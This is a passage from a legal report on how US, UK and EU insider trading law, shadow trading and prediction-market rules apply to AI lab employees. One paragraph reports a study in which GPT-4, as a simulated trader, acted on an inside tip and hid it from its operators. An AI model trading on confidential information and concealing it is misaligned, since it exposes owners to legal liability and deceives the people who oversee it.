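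Under these cases, a lab employee who tells a regulator or a journalist that her employer is hiding a dangerous test result does not commit insider trading if she gains nothing from the disclosure, though she may breach her contract. She does commit insider trading if she short-sells the lab's shares before disclosing the result.

### What happens if the lab approves the trade

Misappropriation depends on deceiving the source of the information, so honesty with the source can defeat the claim. In *O'Hagan*, the Supreme Court said that section 10(b) does not apply if the employee tells the source that he plans to trade on the secret. Freeman (2007), in *Can Disclosure Set You Free?*, described such disclosure as a specific defence to misappropriation charges.

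The disclosure defence does not require the employer's consent. An engineer could email her manager that she is about to bet against a software company because of what she knows about the next model. The lab could dismiss her, sue her under state law or ask a court to stop her, but she would not have deceived the lab. If the lab agreed to the trade, it would struggle even to claim that she was disloyal. The Court recognised that investors could be just as badly off when an employee discloses her plans to her employer as when she hides them, and accepted this as a consequence of the statute's wording.

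A lab that approves staff trades can unintentionally give an employee a defence against an insider trading claim, but only if it knew she planned to trade on its confidential information. If she submits a form asking to sell 100 shares of a software company and leaves out the unannounced model that prompted her, she has not disclosed that plan. Labs can reduce the risk by stating that approval is never permission to use confidential information.

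The defence also requires the employee to tell both the lab and its launch partner if the secret belongs to both. In the SEC's view, a lab that permits trading in a tender offer may itself break Rule 14e-3. The lab's approval does not protect an employee who trades the lab's own shares on inside information, because she owes the duty of disclosure to shareholders, and telling the compliance department does not inform them.

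### Did the trader act on the basis of the information?

An employee who knows a secret may have another reason to trade, such as a tax bill. US courts have disagreed since the 1990s about whether that matters. Axelrod and Engelmyer trace the split through several appeals courts:

| Case and court | What the government must show |
|---|---|
| *Teicher* (1993), Second Circuit | The defendant knowingly possessed the information when trading |
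| *Adler* (1998), Eleventh Circuit | The defendant used it, though possession creates a strong inference of use |
| *Smith* (1998), Ninth Circuit, criminal case | The defendant used it, with no such inference to help prosecutors |
| *Anderson* (2008), Eighth Circuit | The defendant actually used it |

In 2000, the SEC adopted Rule 10b5-1 to settle whether a trader must have used inside information or only known it. The rule, published in the eCFR as *Trading “on the basis of” material nonpublic information in insider trading cases*, requires only that the trader "was aware" of the information when buying or selling. It makes exceptions for some trades arranged before the person learned the information, including those under 10b5-1 plans. Some courts have ignored the rule, and the Supreme Court has never resolved the question. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Court told judges to stop deferring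 to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, which makes the SEC's rule easier to challenge.

The split matters to AI labs because the Ninth Circuit covers California, where many of their staff live. But prosecutors may be able to bring a case in New York if the trade took place on an exchange there, so an employee cannot safely assume that the more lenient standard will apply.

Axelrod and Engelmyer expect insider traders to use AI for a new version of the old excuse that they had another reason to trade. A person who holds inside information asks an AI system about the company, receives a detailed case for buying the shares, and later says he traded because of the analysis. This is little help to him if the court requires only that he was aware of the inside information when he traded. If the court requires that he used the information, the analysis may create reasonable doubt because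 it looks like an independent reason for the trade. A decade ago he could have searched the web for favourable articles, but a tailored analysis is quicker to get and more persuasive.

An employee's excuse that he traded on an AI system's analysis may not convince a jury. Jurors could ask whether he consulted the system only after learning the confidential information, whether he asked about any other companies, and whether the trade was much larger than his usual ones. His prompts could show that he was looking for support for a decision he had already made. Even if he did rely on the analysis, the excuse may fail if he used an internal model that could search the lab's documents, since the analysis might draw on the confidential information itself.

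Some defendants make a related argument, known as the mosaic theory, that they reached their own conclusion by piecing together many harmless fragments of information. The argument works only if no nonpublic fragment is material by itself. Axelrod and Engelmyer note that several prominent defendants, including the hedge fund manager Raj Rajaratnam, tried it and lost.

### Did the trader intend to deceive?

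A breach of Rule 10b-5 requires scienter, an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud. Many courts also accept serious recklessness in civil cases. An employee who trades because she honestly and reasonably believes that the lab has already announced a model lacks that intent. An employee who suspects that it hasn't and avoids checking has a much weaker defense.

To convict someone under the Exchange Act, prosecutors must also prove that he acted willfully. A defendant who proves he did not know of the rule cannot go to prison for breaking it. That protection is unlikely to help staff who have signed a trading policy or attended training on insider trading.

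AI agents that trade for their owners make intent harder to assess. Manabat describes a 2024 study by Apollo Research in which GPT-4, acting as a stock trader in a simulation, traded on an inside tip and then hid this from its operators. An employee who gave a trading agent access to his work messages might find that it had bought shares because of a message he never read. He could argue that he did not know the secret and deceived nobody. Prosecutors could reply that giving the agent access to confidential messages was reckless. Courts have not yet firmly settled the question.

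### Three lab employees

The three people in this example work at a listed lab. An engineer learns that the next model, which investors expect in January, will be six months late. She sells 10,000 of her shares at $95, and the price drops to $80 when the lab announces the delay. A policy adviser tells an old friend that a strong model will launch next week, and the friend spends $10,000 on call options on the lab's shares and makes $9,200. An accountant overhears in the canteen that an unreleased model has scored 91% on a coding test, compared with 70% for the best public model, and buys $5,000 of the lab's shares.

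| Question | Engineer who sells | Adviser who tips | Accountant who overhears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nonpublic? | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the lab has published the score |
| Material? | Almost certainly | Probably | Uncertain |
| Breach of duty? | Yes, to shareholders | Yes, if the tip was a gift or a trade of favours | Yes, if he trades on material information |
| On the basis of it? | Yes, if awareness is enough | Yes, if it prompted the friend's trade | Probably |
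| Intent? | Likely | Depends on what she expected the friend to do | Depends on whether he knew the score was secret and important |

The engineer's best defence is that she would have sold anyway. If her emails from before she learned of the delay show that she had decided to sell 10,000 shares that week to buy a house, she might win in a court that requires proof that she used the information. In New York she would probably lose. Her manager's approval would not help her in either court.

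The adviser made no money, but under *Salman* that is a poor defence if she meant to do her friend a favour. If she let the date slip while complaining about her workload, she received no benefit and probably did not break the rule. Her friend might still be liable if the two had a habit of sharing confidences, because he would then owe her a duty of his own. If he passed the tip to his brother, the brother's liability would depend partly on what he knew or should have known about its source.

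The accountant's duty comes from his job, so it makes little difference that he heard the score without anyone giving it to him. O'Hagan had not worked on the Pillsbury bid either. A stranger who overheard the score at the next table in a restaurant would be in a better position. In 1984 a federal judge in Oklahoma cleared Barry Switzer, an American football coach who had bought shares in a company after overhearing an executive at an athletics meeting discuss its possible sale. The executive had not meant to tip him, and Switzer owed no duty to the company.

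The accountant's best defence is that the score was not material. A single score may be a poor guide to sales, and labs often publish impressive results that barely move share prices. But a lead of 21 points over every public model could be material, especially if he also knew that the launch was close. His defence would depend on a court's later judgment, made when everyone knew how the shares had reacted.

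### Penalties for individuals

The SEC can ask a court for a civil penalty of up to three times the profit gained or loss avoided, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the statutes. It can also seek disgorgement, an order to hand over the profit. The engineer avoided a loss of $150,000, so she could face a penalty of up to $450,000 on top of repaying the $150,000 with interest. The adviser earned nothing, but she could face a penalty of up to $27,600 based on her friend's profit.

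To calculate the penalty, the statute measures profit by the share price a reasonable time after the news becomes public. A trader who keeps the shares and later loses that gain can still face a penalty based on it.

For a willful violation of the Exchange Act, an individual faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million. Prosecutors can also use a securities fraud statute, 18 U.S.C. 1348, which carries up to 25 years. It covers the securities of companies that have to file public reports with the SEC, so it applies to trades in Anthropic's shares but generally not to trades in a private lab's shares. Sentences are usually far below these limits. The trial court gave O'Hagan 41 months, and Winans received 18.

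In June 2026 the Supreme Court made it easier for the SEC to recover illegal profits. Ongkaruck Sripetch had manipulated the share prices of more than 20 very small companies, and the SEC sought more than $4.1 million from him in disgorgement. He argued that the SEC first had to prove that investors had lost money. The Second Circuit had required such proof, but the First and Ninth Circuits had not. All nine justices ruled against him, as Foley & Lardner explain in *Supreme Court Unanimously Upholds SEC Disgorgement Powers in Sripetch v. SEC* (2026). The SEC must show that the defendant violated investors' legally protected interests, but not that investors lost money.

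This matters for insider trading because losses are hard to trace. When the engineer sold her shares on the Nasdaq, the buyers were anonymous and would probably have bought from someone else at the same price. Before *Sripetch*, she could have argued in New York that the SEC had not identified anyone she had harmed financially.

The Court did not decide whether the SEC may send disgorged money to the US Treasury when it cannot find victims to repay, which Foley & Lardner consider a particular problem in insider trading cases. It also warned the SEC against seeking penalties under the name of disgorgement, according to Goodwin's *Supreme Court Clarifies Scope of SEC’s Disgorgement Authority in Sripetch v. SEC* (2026). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote separately that the SEC obtained $6.1 billion in disgorgement in fiscal 2024 and returned only $345 million to investors. Defendants will probably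 use those figures to argue that disgorgement has become a punishment. Even if they succeed, the SEC can still seek the civil penalty of three times the profit without finding a victim to repay.

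## Trading the shares of other companies

An employee who knows about a strong new model may make more by trading another company's shares than by trading the lab's own. The lab may have no listed shares, or may belong to a large group whose share price barely moves when a model launches. A small software company with a competing product, however, could lose a tenth of its value in a day. Lawyers use the term "shadow trading" for using confidential information from one company to trade the securities of another company that the information also affects.

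The SEC has taken one shadow trading case, *SEC v. Panuwat*, to a jury, and it won. The case involved cancer drugs, but the defendant's situation was close to that of a lab employee who trades shares in a software company.

### Seven minutes at Medivation

In 2016 Matthew Panuwat was head of business development at Medivation, a cancer-drug company that several larger companies wanted to buy, and he helped look for a buyer. Medivation's bankers had given him a presentation comparing the company with similar ones, including Incyte, another mid-sized maker of cancer drugs. Investors expected a sale but did not know the price or exact timing.

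On 18 August Medivation's chief executive told Panuwat and twelve colleagues by email that Pfizer, the eventual buyer, wanted the deal done "this weekend", and named a price. Seven minutes later Panuwat started buying call options on Incyte. He spent $117,000, about half his annual salary and more than he had put into any previous trade, according to Proskauer's *Court Upholds SEC’s Victory in “Shadow Trading” Case* (2024). The options would pay out only if Incyte's shares rose above prices they had not yet reached. His orders made up 70% to 84% of the day's trading in each of the three options he bought.

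Medivation announced the sale on 22 August. Its shares rose 20%, according to The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider “Shadow” Theory of Insider Trading*, and Incyte's rose 7.7%. Incyte had no part in the deal, but it was one of the few similar companies left for large drug companies to buy. Panuwat sold his options for about $240,000, double what he had paid.

The SEC sued him on 17 August 2021, one day short of five years after the first purchase. The SEC has five years to seek a penalty for insider trading, so a lab employee who has heard nothing for years after a trade could still be sued.

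### The trial and the penalty

According to O'Melveny's *Jury Verdicts in Novel Cases Foreshadow More Aggressive Government Approach* (2024), the judge told the jurors that the SEC had to prove four points: that Panuwat owed Medivation a duty of "trust, confidence or confidentiality"; that he knew, or was in a position where he should have known, that buying the options violated that duty; that he had nonpublic information that was material to Incyte's securities; and that he bought the options on the basis of that information.

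The SEC argued that the duty had three sources. The first was Medivation's insider trading policy, which, as Proskauer quotes it, barred staff from using inside information to trade in any other listed company, "including all significant collaborators, customers, partners, suppliers or competitors". The second was a confidentiality agreement Panuwat had signed, which forbade him to use the company's information for personal benefit. The third was common law (law made through judges' decisions), under which an employee owes a duty to an employer who entrusts him with a secret.

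Panuwat testified that he would probably have made the same trades without the email. He said a Goldman Sachs report had made him interested in Incyte and that he wanted to reinvest other trading gains to reduce his taxes. He had not given SEC investigators either reason, and in an earlier deposition he had said he could not remember why he traded. The jury found him liable in April 2024 after about two hours of deliberation.

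In September 2024 Judge William Orrick upheld the verdict and fined Panuwat $321,197.40, the maximum. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2023) gives the profit alleged by the SEC as $107,066, a third of the fine. Freshfields' *Judge Upholds Jury Verdict in SEC’s First “Shadow Trading” Case* (2024) gives his actual profit as $120,031. The figures probably differ because the statute measures profit by the price soon after the news, and Panuwat sold later. The judge declined to bar him from serving as an officer or director of a public company, and prosecutors brought no criminal charges.

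### Evidence that other insiders do it

The term "shadow trading" comes from a 2021 paper of that name by Mihir Mehta, David Reeb and Wanli Zhao in *The Accounting Review*. They had no direct record of insiders' trades in other companies, because US insiders have to report only trades in their own company's securities. They instead used measures of informed trading, which are patterns in market data suggesting that some traders know more than others.

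Mehta and his colleagues found more informed trading in the shares of a company's business partners and competitors before the company released important private news. They also found that this trading fell when changes in regulation and in companies' own rules made shadow trading harder. They concluded that shadow trading is widespread.

The first finding is weak evidence that insiders traded, since a hedge fund that had done good research could produce the same result. The second is stronger evidence, because a company's trading rules apply to its staff but not to outside investors. Neither finding identifies any individual trader, and the study does not cover AI labs.

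### The appeal

Panuwat appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California. Three judges heard the case on 11 June 2026. Most of the argument concerned the word "including" in Medivation's policy. Panuwat says that the list after it is complete, so the policy covered only collaborators, customers, partners, suppliers and competitors, and that Incyte was none of these. Judge Orrick had read the list as examples.

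Judge Lawrence VanDyke found the SEC's reading of the policy a "stretch" and its argument "very fuzzy", according to Akin Gump's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026). He thought the policy unambiguously favoured Panuwat. He pressed the SEC on whether a written policy should prevail over the general duty of someone entrusted with a secret, and the SEC replied that the court did not need to decide. He said the case would need a new trial if the trial judge had given the jury even one legally incorrect basis for its verdict.

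Judge Jacqueline Nguyen was more sceptical of Panuwat. She suggested that the policy's drafters "knew what they were doing" when they chose broad words, and she questioned whether he had raised one of his main arguments too late. She thought any evidence that Medivation and Incyte were competitors would save the verdict, even if a jury instruction was wrong. At the trial, Medivation's banker had said the industry was not like that of Coke and Pepsi, which compete directly for the same customers.

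Akin Gump thinks Panuwat is unlikely to win more than a new trial. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026. If it upholds the verdict, it will be the first federal appeals court to accept the theory.

### Whether lab staff owe a duty covering other companies' shares

Under Judge Orrick's ruling, an employee who uses a lab's secrets to trade other companies' shares breaches a duty to the lab, even if the lab has never mentioned such trades. He held that the duty "is independent from written or express agreements", and that an employer may expect staff to use its secrets only for its benefit. The SEC therefore did not have to show that Panuwat understood Medivation's policy to cover Incyte. *Shadow Trading Conviction Draws Maximum Penalty* (Baker and Erroll, 2024) reports that the judge thought requiring proof that Panuwat knew Medivation prohibited the trades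 would largely defeat the purpose of the duty.

The duty is less certain for outsiders with early access. Launch partners and testing organisations are not the lab's employees, so what they may do with a secret depends mainly on their contracts. Skadden's *When AI Models Access Nonpublic Information* (2026) warns that a nondisclosure agreement may forbid using information for any financial benefit, which would cover trades in companies the agreement never names. A contract that only requires secrecy gives weaker support for a claim, because a person can trade on a secret without disclosing it.

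Proskauer points out that a company using its own confidential information for its own benefit does not breach the duty that bound Panuwat. A lab that bet against software companies before a launch might therefore escape liability under the misappropriation theory, although an employee who secretly made the same bet would not. The lab would still have to check that none of the information belonged to a customer or partner.

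### Whether a model's abilities are material to another company

The jury in *Panuwat* had to decide whether reasonable Incyte investors would have thought the news about Medivation significantly changed the information available about Incyte. A lab employee's case would likewise depend on how reasonable investors in the company whose shares he traded would view what he knew. A test score can greatly interest everyone in AI without mattering to the shareholders of a particular software company.

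This was easier to prove with takeovers than it would be with a model launch. An SEC economist testified that when one company announces a merger, the shares of others in its industry typically rise. Share price reactions to new models are less predictable. Shares in security companies fell after the Mythos leak in March 2026 and rose after the encryption warning in December. The average release moves even the most exposed shares only slightly.

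The probability test from *Basic v. Levinson* shows how the extra uncertainty reduces the value of a secret. Suppose investors put the chance of a launch next month at 20%, and an employee knows it is 60%. If the launch happens, there is a 50% chance that investors will see it as a threat to a certain software company, and its shares will then fall 7%. Otherwise they won't move. The employee's information is worth

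(0.60 − 0.20) × 0.50 × 7% = 1.4%

If investors were certain to see a threat, it would be worth 2.8%. An employee who has read a launch plan naming the company's product has reason to put the middle figure well above 50%, and the employee's information is more likely to be material.

Secrets about a lab's business can be easier to judge than secrets about a model's abilities. If a lab plans to move a large share of its computing to a small chipmaker's hardware, the lab's staff know something about the chipmaker's future revenue. An order of the same size might hardly matter to the largest chipmaker. The table applies these points to four trades.

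| What the employee knows | What the employee trades | Is the information material to that company? |
|---|---|---|
| The next model will do most of what one company's main product does | Put options on that company | Probably, if the launch is close |
| The next model is far better at finding software flaws | Shares in a leading security company | Arguable, since such news has pushed these shares both ways |
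| The lab will place a very large order with a small chipmaker | Shares in that chipmaker | Almost certainly |
| The next model scores a few points higher on a reasoning test | Shares in a large chipmaker | Probably not |

Confidential information that affects a whole sector can still be material if it would matter to investors in the company whose shares the employee traded. The size of the sector does not make the trade lawful, but it makes materiality harder for the SEC to prove, because news that affects fifty companies slightly may not be important to investors in any one of them.

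### How specific the link must be

Judge Orrick wrote in 2023 that the SEC had to show a "market connection" between Medivation and Incyte. Two investment fund associations and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected to that phrase in *Brief of Amici Curiae Managed Funds Association, Alternative Investment Management Association* (2025), which supported neither side. They argue that almost any two companies in an industry have some connection, and that regulators could always find one after both share prices had moved. They say the SEC should have to show that the particular information would have mattered to investors in the particular company.

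The evidence against Panuwat would probably have met their stricter test. Before Panuwat's trade, one analyst had written that interest in buying Medivation highlighted Incyte's appeal, and another that a shortage of good biotech companies should support both share prices. But the Ninth Circuit may leave the question open, because Panuwat does not dispute on appeal that the information was material.

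In a case against lab staff, documents from before the launch would probably matter more than price charts from after it. An internal memo listing the products a model is meant to replace would be similar evidence to the bankers' presentation in Panuwat's case. Press coverage of the 2026 sell-offs also helps the SEC because it shows that investors already connected Anthropic's launches with certain software and security shares. An employee who bought put options on one of those companies minutes after reading a launch memo would find it hard to argue that the link was unforeseeable.

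The SEC would find it harder to challenge a trade in a company that no analyst, colleague or newspaper had linked to AI, even if the trade was profitable. The trader might have worked out the connection himself. If so, the underlying secret would still be nonpublic, but it would be less clear that a reasonable investor would have seen its importance.

### The argument against liability

Section 10(b) punishes deception, and critics of the verdict doubt that Medivation was deceived. Suppose a lab bars staff from trading its own shares and those of its customers and suppliers, and an engineer bets against a software company that is neither a customer nor a supplier. He has followed the lab's only instructions on trading, so it is hard to say he was pretending to be loyal. The Managed Funds Association and its allies make a similar point about contracts between companies, arguing that someone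 who does what an agreement allows is not pretending.

Critics also object to the theory's effects. Kayla Kershen, whose work The Regulatory Review summarises, argues that tying liability to company policies will be unfair because the policies vary so much. If two engineers made the same trade on the same kind of secret, one could be liable and the other not, because their employers' policies were worded differently. J.W. Verret and Gregory Lawrence add that the theory discourages insiders from trading anywhere in their industry, so share prices reflect less of what insiders know.

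The SEC replies that the case was ordinary misappropriation. Its enforcement director called it "insider trading, pure and simple" after the verdict (SEC, 2024). On this view, the confidential information was Medivation's property, Panuwat secretly used it to enrich himself, and it makes no difference which shares he bought. Likewise, O'Hagan's firm did not need a rule naming Pillsbury for his trades in its securities to be misappropriation. Outcomes also vary between employers for a good reason, since an owner may allow one person to use its property and refuse another.

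The reply is convincing where staff have signed an agreement not to use the lab's information for personal benefit, because the lab has told them what it expects. It is less convincing where the lab deliberately wrote a narrow trading policy, since courts often let a specific rule prevail over a general one. Judge VanDyke's unanswered question concerns this conflict. The argument about prices is the weakest for AI launches. If the news is due next week, an employee's trade makes prices more accurate for a few days, and the people who trade with him lose money.

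### How a company's policy can create the duty

A broad trading policy creates a written duty that the SEC can enforce against a company's staff, while a narrow one may give a defence to an employee who exploits the company's secrets. The table shows how different wording might affect a trade like Panuwat's in the US.

| What the policy covers | Likely effect on an employee who trades another company's shares |
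|---|---|
| Any listed company, when the employee holds information material to it | The policy creates a clear duty not to trade |
| Other companies, "including" competitors and partners | The parties can dispute whether the list is complete, as in *Panuwat* |
| Only competitors, customers and suppliers | The employee can argue that other trades are allowed, and the SEC can fall back on the general duty |
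| Only the employer's own shares | Much the same, with more room for the SEC to argue that the policy never addressed the question |
| Other companies' shares, with express permission to trade them on the employer's secrets | The permission probably defeats a misappropriation claim |

Panuwat told the Ninth Circuit that upholding the verdict would let companies adopt vague policies, according to Law360's *Ex-Pharma Exec Fights SEC 'Shadow Trading' Win At 9th Circ*. A vague policy poses little risk to the company, since the SEC pursued only Panuwat, not Medivation, but staff risk guessing wrong about what it allows. But Freshfields says shareholders might sue a company over its policy's wording, and insurers might charge more if the policy does not prohibit shadow trading.

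About 20% of the companies that the law firm White & Case surveyed specifically prohibited shadow trading, according to the newsletter Securities Docket. The other companies' policies may still cover it in general terms.

Choosing between a broad rule and a list of named companies is harder for an AI lab than for a drug company. Medivation had a handful of comparable companies, but a general-purpose model might affect many industries, such as law, accounting, software and advertising. Staff who always know about the next model could rarely be sure that a broad rule allowed them to buy a particular company's shares. A list is easier to follow, but it will miss some affected companies and may reveal what the lab is about to launch.

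Enforcement may also change with the administration. Skadden notes a view that the current SEC is less interested in novel theories such as shadow trading. But the SEC could still bring a case over a trade made now under later leadership, because the limit for doing so is five years.

### Staff in London and Paris

European law avoids most of this argument because the EU's Market Abuse Regulation of 2014 does not require a breach of duty. The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. The regulation covers inside information, meaning precise, nonpublic information that relates "directly or indirectly" to a company or its securities and would probably have a significant effect on their price. The word "indirectly" makes the definition cover much of what lawyers call shadow trading. Anyone who gets such information through a job may not trade on it, and neither may anyone else who knows,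 or ought to know, that it is inside information.

Under European rules, the employer's permission is no defence, because the rules protect the market rather than the owner of the secret. Vincent Chiarella, the New York printer who worked out takeover targets, would probably have lost his case in Europe. A stranger who overheard a launch date in a restaurant, understood what it meant and traded on it might lose too. A person can also break the rules by passing on inside information outside the normal course of work, even if they gain nothing from it.

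The law still requires that a person use the information, but the EU's Court of Justice held in *Spector Photo Group* (2009) that authorities may presume this if someone trades while holding inside information. The trader then has to rebut the presumption. Under UK criminal law, defendants have a defence if they can show that they would have made the trade anyway.

Two other rulings are relevant to uncertain news about AI. In *Lafonta* (2015), the Court of Justice held that information can be precise even if nobody can tell whether the price will rise or fall. Not knowing the direction is therefore no defence for an employee who buys both a call and a put before a launch. In *Geltl v Daimler* (2012), the court held that information about a future event is precise only if the event has a realistic prospect of happening, and that a larger potential effect on the price does not lower that threshold.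 A 5% chance of a dramatic breakthrough might thus be material in the US but too unlikely to count in Europe. An existing test result is a present fact and can be inside information by itself.

Under the UK's Criminal Justice Act 1993, inside information must concern particular companies, not securities in general, but it counts as relating to a company if it may affect that company's business prospects. The maximum sentence for insider dealing is ten years in prison, and the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK regulator, can impose unlimited fines without a criminal trial. French law allows up to five years in prison and a fine of up to €100 million, or ten times the profit if that is more.

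The applicable rules depend on where the shares trade as well as where the employee works. An engineer in London who buys options on a US exchange is subject to US law. The EU rules may apply too, because many large American shares also trade on German platforms.

Suppose a researcher in London learns that her lab will launch a legal research tool next week that does most of what a London-listed publisher's products do. The lab's policy doesn't mention publishers, and her manager approves her plan to short the publisher's shares, knowing the reason for it. The approval would not help her in London, where the case would depend on whether the news was precise and likely to move the publisher's share price significantly. If the same thing happened in New York, the approval would probably defeat a misappropriation claim.

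A colleague in Paris knows only that the next model is much better at writing code, and he bets against ten French technology companies. He has a better defence, because his information may be too general to support a conclusion about any one of them. If he has also seen a launch plan that names one of the ten, his bet against that company is the most likely to be illegal.

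## Prediction markets, cryptocurrency and commodities

Lab staff can also profit from confidential information without trading any company's shares. They can bet on a prediction market about whether their lab will release a model by a certain date, or bet against bitcoin if they know of a weakness in the cryptography it relies on. Rule 10b-5 generally doesn't cover these bets because they don't involve securities. Prosecutors have to rely on commodities law and the wire fraud statute, and courts are still deciding how broadly those laws apply.

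### How an event contract works

An event contract pays a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens (a "yes" contract) or if it doesn't (a "no" contract). If "yes" costs 30 cents, traders collectively put the chance at about 30%. The best-known prediction markets are Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, and Polymarket, whose main platform runs on cryptocurrency.

Suppose a platform offers a contract on whether a lab will release its next model by Sunday, and "yes" costs 30 cents. An employee knows that the lab has set the release for Friday. For $10,000 she can buy about 33,333 contracts, which will pay $33,333 if the launch goes ahead, a profit of $23,333. Even if she allows a 5% chance of a delay past Sunday, her expected profit on each contract is

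0.95 × $1 − $0.30 = $0.65

or about $21,700 in total. The same secret is worth much less on the stock market, because the average release moves share prices so little. A share trader also has to guess how investors will react to the model. The employee with the event contract only has to know whether the lab will release it.

Her profit would probably be smaller in practice, because few people may be willing to sell at 30 cents. If she could spend only half her money at that price and had to pay 50 cents for the rest, she would get about 26,667 contracts and make about $16,667. She could also lose her whole stake because of the contract's wording. Mythos Preview, for example, went only to selected partners, so a contract that required general availability would have paid the people who bet on "no".

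### Commodities law and the "Eddie Murphy rule"

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) enforces the Commodity Exchange Act, which governs futures, swaps and some other dealings in commodities. Section 6(c)(1) of the Act and the CFTC's Rule 180.1, adopted in 2011, forbid deception in connection with a swap, a futures contract or the sale of a commodity in interstate commerce. Both closely follow Rule 10b-5.

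Commodities law has no general rule that insiders must disclose what they know or refrain from trading. A grain company that expects a poor harvest may buy wheat futures before anyone else finds out, because companies use these markets to hedge such risks. Akin Gump's *DOJ and CFTC Bring New Insider Trading Cases in Prediction Markets* (2026) therefore expects prosecutors to rely on the misappropriation theory. Debevoise's *Polymarket Insider Trading Charges Illustrate DOJ and CFTC Prediction Markets Enforcement Strategy* (2026) notes that this theory could apply to anyone who misappropriates proprietary information to bet on event contracts. The theory fits well when an employee secretly bets on her lab's release date. If she told the lab beforehand, she could probably raise the same disclosure defence as a share trader.

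Materiality also differs in prediction markets, because it depends on the contract. The name of a lab's next model would matter little to its shareholders, but it would determine the payout of a contract on that name. A previously immaterial fact can become material as soon as a platform lists a contract about it.

A stricter rule, which Congress added to section 4c(a) of the Act in 2010, applies to government information. Lawyers call it the "Eddie Murphy rule" after the 1983 film *Trading Places*, in which Murphy's character profits from an unpublished government report on the orange crop. The rule bars federal employees and agents from using nonpublic information from their jobs to trade futures, commodity options or swaps for personal gain. It also covers people who steal the information or knowingly trade on an official's illegal tip. An American official who tested an unreleased model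 and bet on its launch could break this rule, but the rule would not normally apply to a lab employee using the lab's own secrets.

Willful violations of the Act carry up to ten years in prison. In a civil case, the CFTC can seek three times the trader's gain or a fixed sum, whichever is larger.

### One dismissal and two prosecutions

OpenAI confirmed in February 2026 that it had dismissed an employee for using its confidential information to bet on prediction markets. It did not publicly identify the employee or the bets, so outsiders cannot tell how much the person made or whether the bets concerned a model. A company can dismiss someone for breaking its rules without showing that they broke the law. The two prosecutions that Akin Gump described in June 2026 involve a Google engineer and a soldier, not the dismissed OpenAI employee.

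Prosecutors and the CFTC charged the engineer, Michele Spagnuolo, on 27 May 2026. They allege that he used Google's internal systems to see which people would top its 2025 "Year in Search" rankings, then bet on the results on Polymarket. According to Akin Gump, he allegedly risked about $2.7 million, made about $1.2 million, and used cryptocurrency transfers to hide where the money came from. One winning bet was that the singer D4vd would be the year's most-searched person, according to a *Wired* report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

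Spagnuolo asked the court in September to dismiss the criminal charges. His lawyers do not outright deny that he made money from Google's internal information. They argue that his bets were not swaps, that the rankings had no commercial value to Google, and that US law does not apply to him. He is not an American citizen, he lived in Zurich, and the platform he used is banned in the United States. The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion as of early December 2026.

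The soldier, Gannon Van Dyke, is a special forces master sergeant who prosecutors say helped plan the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Inquisitr's *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000* (2026) reports that, according to the indictment, he signed a nondisclosure agreement about the mission on 8 December 2025 and opened a Polymarket account on 26 December. ABC News' *Jury selection starts in trial of soldier who placed Polymarket bets* (2026) reports that he allegedly spent $33,934 on 13 trades between 27 December and 2 January and made a profit of $409,881. He has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyers have suggested that he could have relied on public information.

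The CFTC is not a party to Van Dyke's case but filed an amicus brief in it in August 2026. The judge, Margaret Garnett, allowed the agency to oppose his motion to dismiss, according to Law360's *CFTC Weighs In On Criminal Case Over Soldier's Maduro Bet*. She later denied the motion but left it to the trial to settle whether his bets were swaps. Jury selection began on 7 December 2026, in what ABC News calls the first insider trading trial involving a prediction market. No court has yet found that Van Dyke or Spagnuolo broke the law.

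Judge Garnett also barred Van Dyke's lawyers from telling jurors that he is innocent because he followed his nondisclosure agreements, though she might reconsider if he testifies. His lawyer had argued that he never revealed any details of the operation. A lab employee who bets on a launch date without telling anyone could make the same argument, but this ruling suggests it may not succeed.

### Whether a bet on a model is a swap

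Three of the five charges against Van Dyke may depend on whether his contracts were swaps, according to Inquisitr. The Act's definition of a swap includes contracts whose payment depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". Almost any event could have such a consequence, so the definition, read literally, might cover most bets.

Spagnuolo's lawyers say that reading would turn a charity raffle or a local ping-pong match into a financial instrument. Some judges share the concern. According to Blockport's *Judge rejects Polymarket, Robinhood injunctions*, Judge Maloney found in June 2026 that sports contracts probably aren't swaps, because Congress wrote the definition after the 2008 crisis to control risks from large financial institutions. Law360's *How 'Swap' Fight Underpins Prediction Market Enforcement* explains that federal power to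 police these markets depends on how courts settle the question.

Prosecutors in Van Dyke's case argued that the Maduro contracts were "inherently economic" and would qualify as swaps even under a test from the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court (Tupikova, 2026, *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps*). The defence replied that Van Dyke was gambling and that Maduro's removal had no direct economic effect. Judge Garnett asked the defence to consider Venezuela's oil wealth (Fisher, 2026, *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet*).

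A contract on the release of a major model looks more like the Maduro contracts than like a sports bet, because software and security shares have fallen on news of Anthropic's models and companies plan their spending around what the next models will do. A contract on a new model's name would be much harder to call a swap. Contracts on which lab will top a public leaderboard fall in between. Customers use leaderboards to choose products, but small changes in rank may not affect anyone's revenue.

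Some contracts about listed labs may fall under securities law. A contract that depends on an event directly affecting one company's finances may be a "security-based swap", which the SEC regulates and Rule 10b-5 covers. A contract on Anthropic's quarterly revenue would be more likely to qualify than one on a routine model release.

### Whether a lab's secret is property

Wire fraud law can apply whether or not the asset traded is a security or a swap. It covers any scheme to obtain money or property by deception using interstate or international electronic communications, and it carries up to 20 years in prison. After the Supreme Court held in *Carpenter* that the *Wall Street Journal*'s unpublished columns were its property, prosecutors could treat the misuse of a company's confidential information as a kind of theft. The Second Circuit has since narrowed that approach.

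Nathaniel Chastain was head of product at OpenSea, an online marketplace for NFTs (unique digital tokens often linked to images). He helped choose which NFTs to feature on the company's homepage, and featured NFTs tended to rise in price. Prosecutors said he secretly bought some of them before they were featured and sold them afterwards at a profit. A jury convicted him of wire fraud and money laundering in 2023, after the trial judge said that OpenSea's confidential information could be property even if it had no commercial value.

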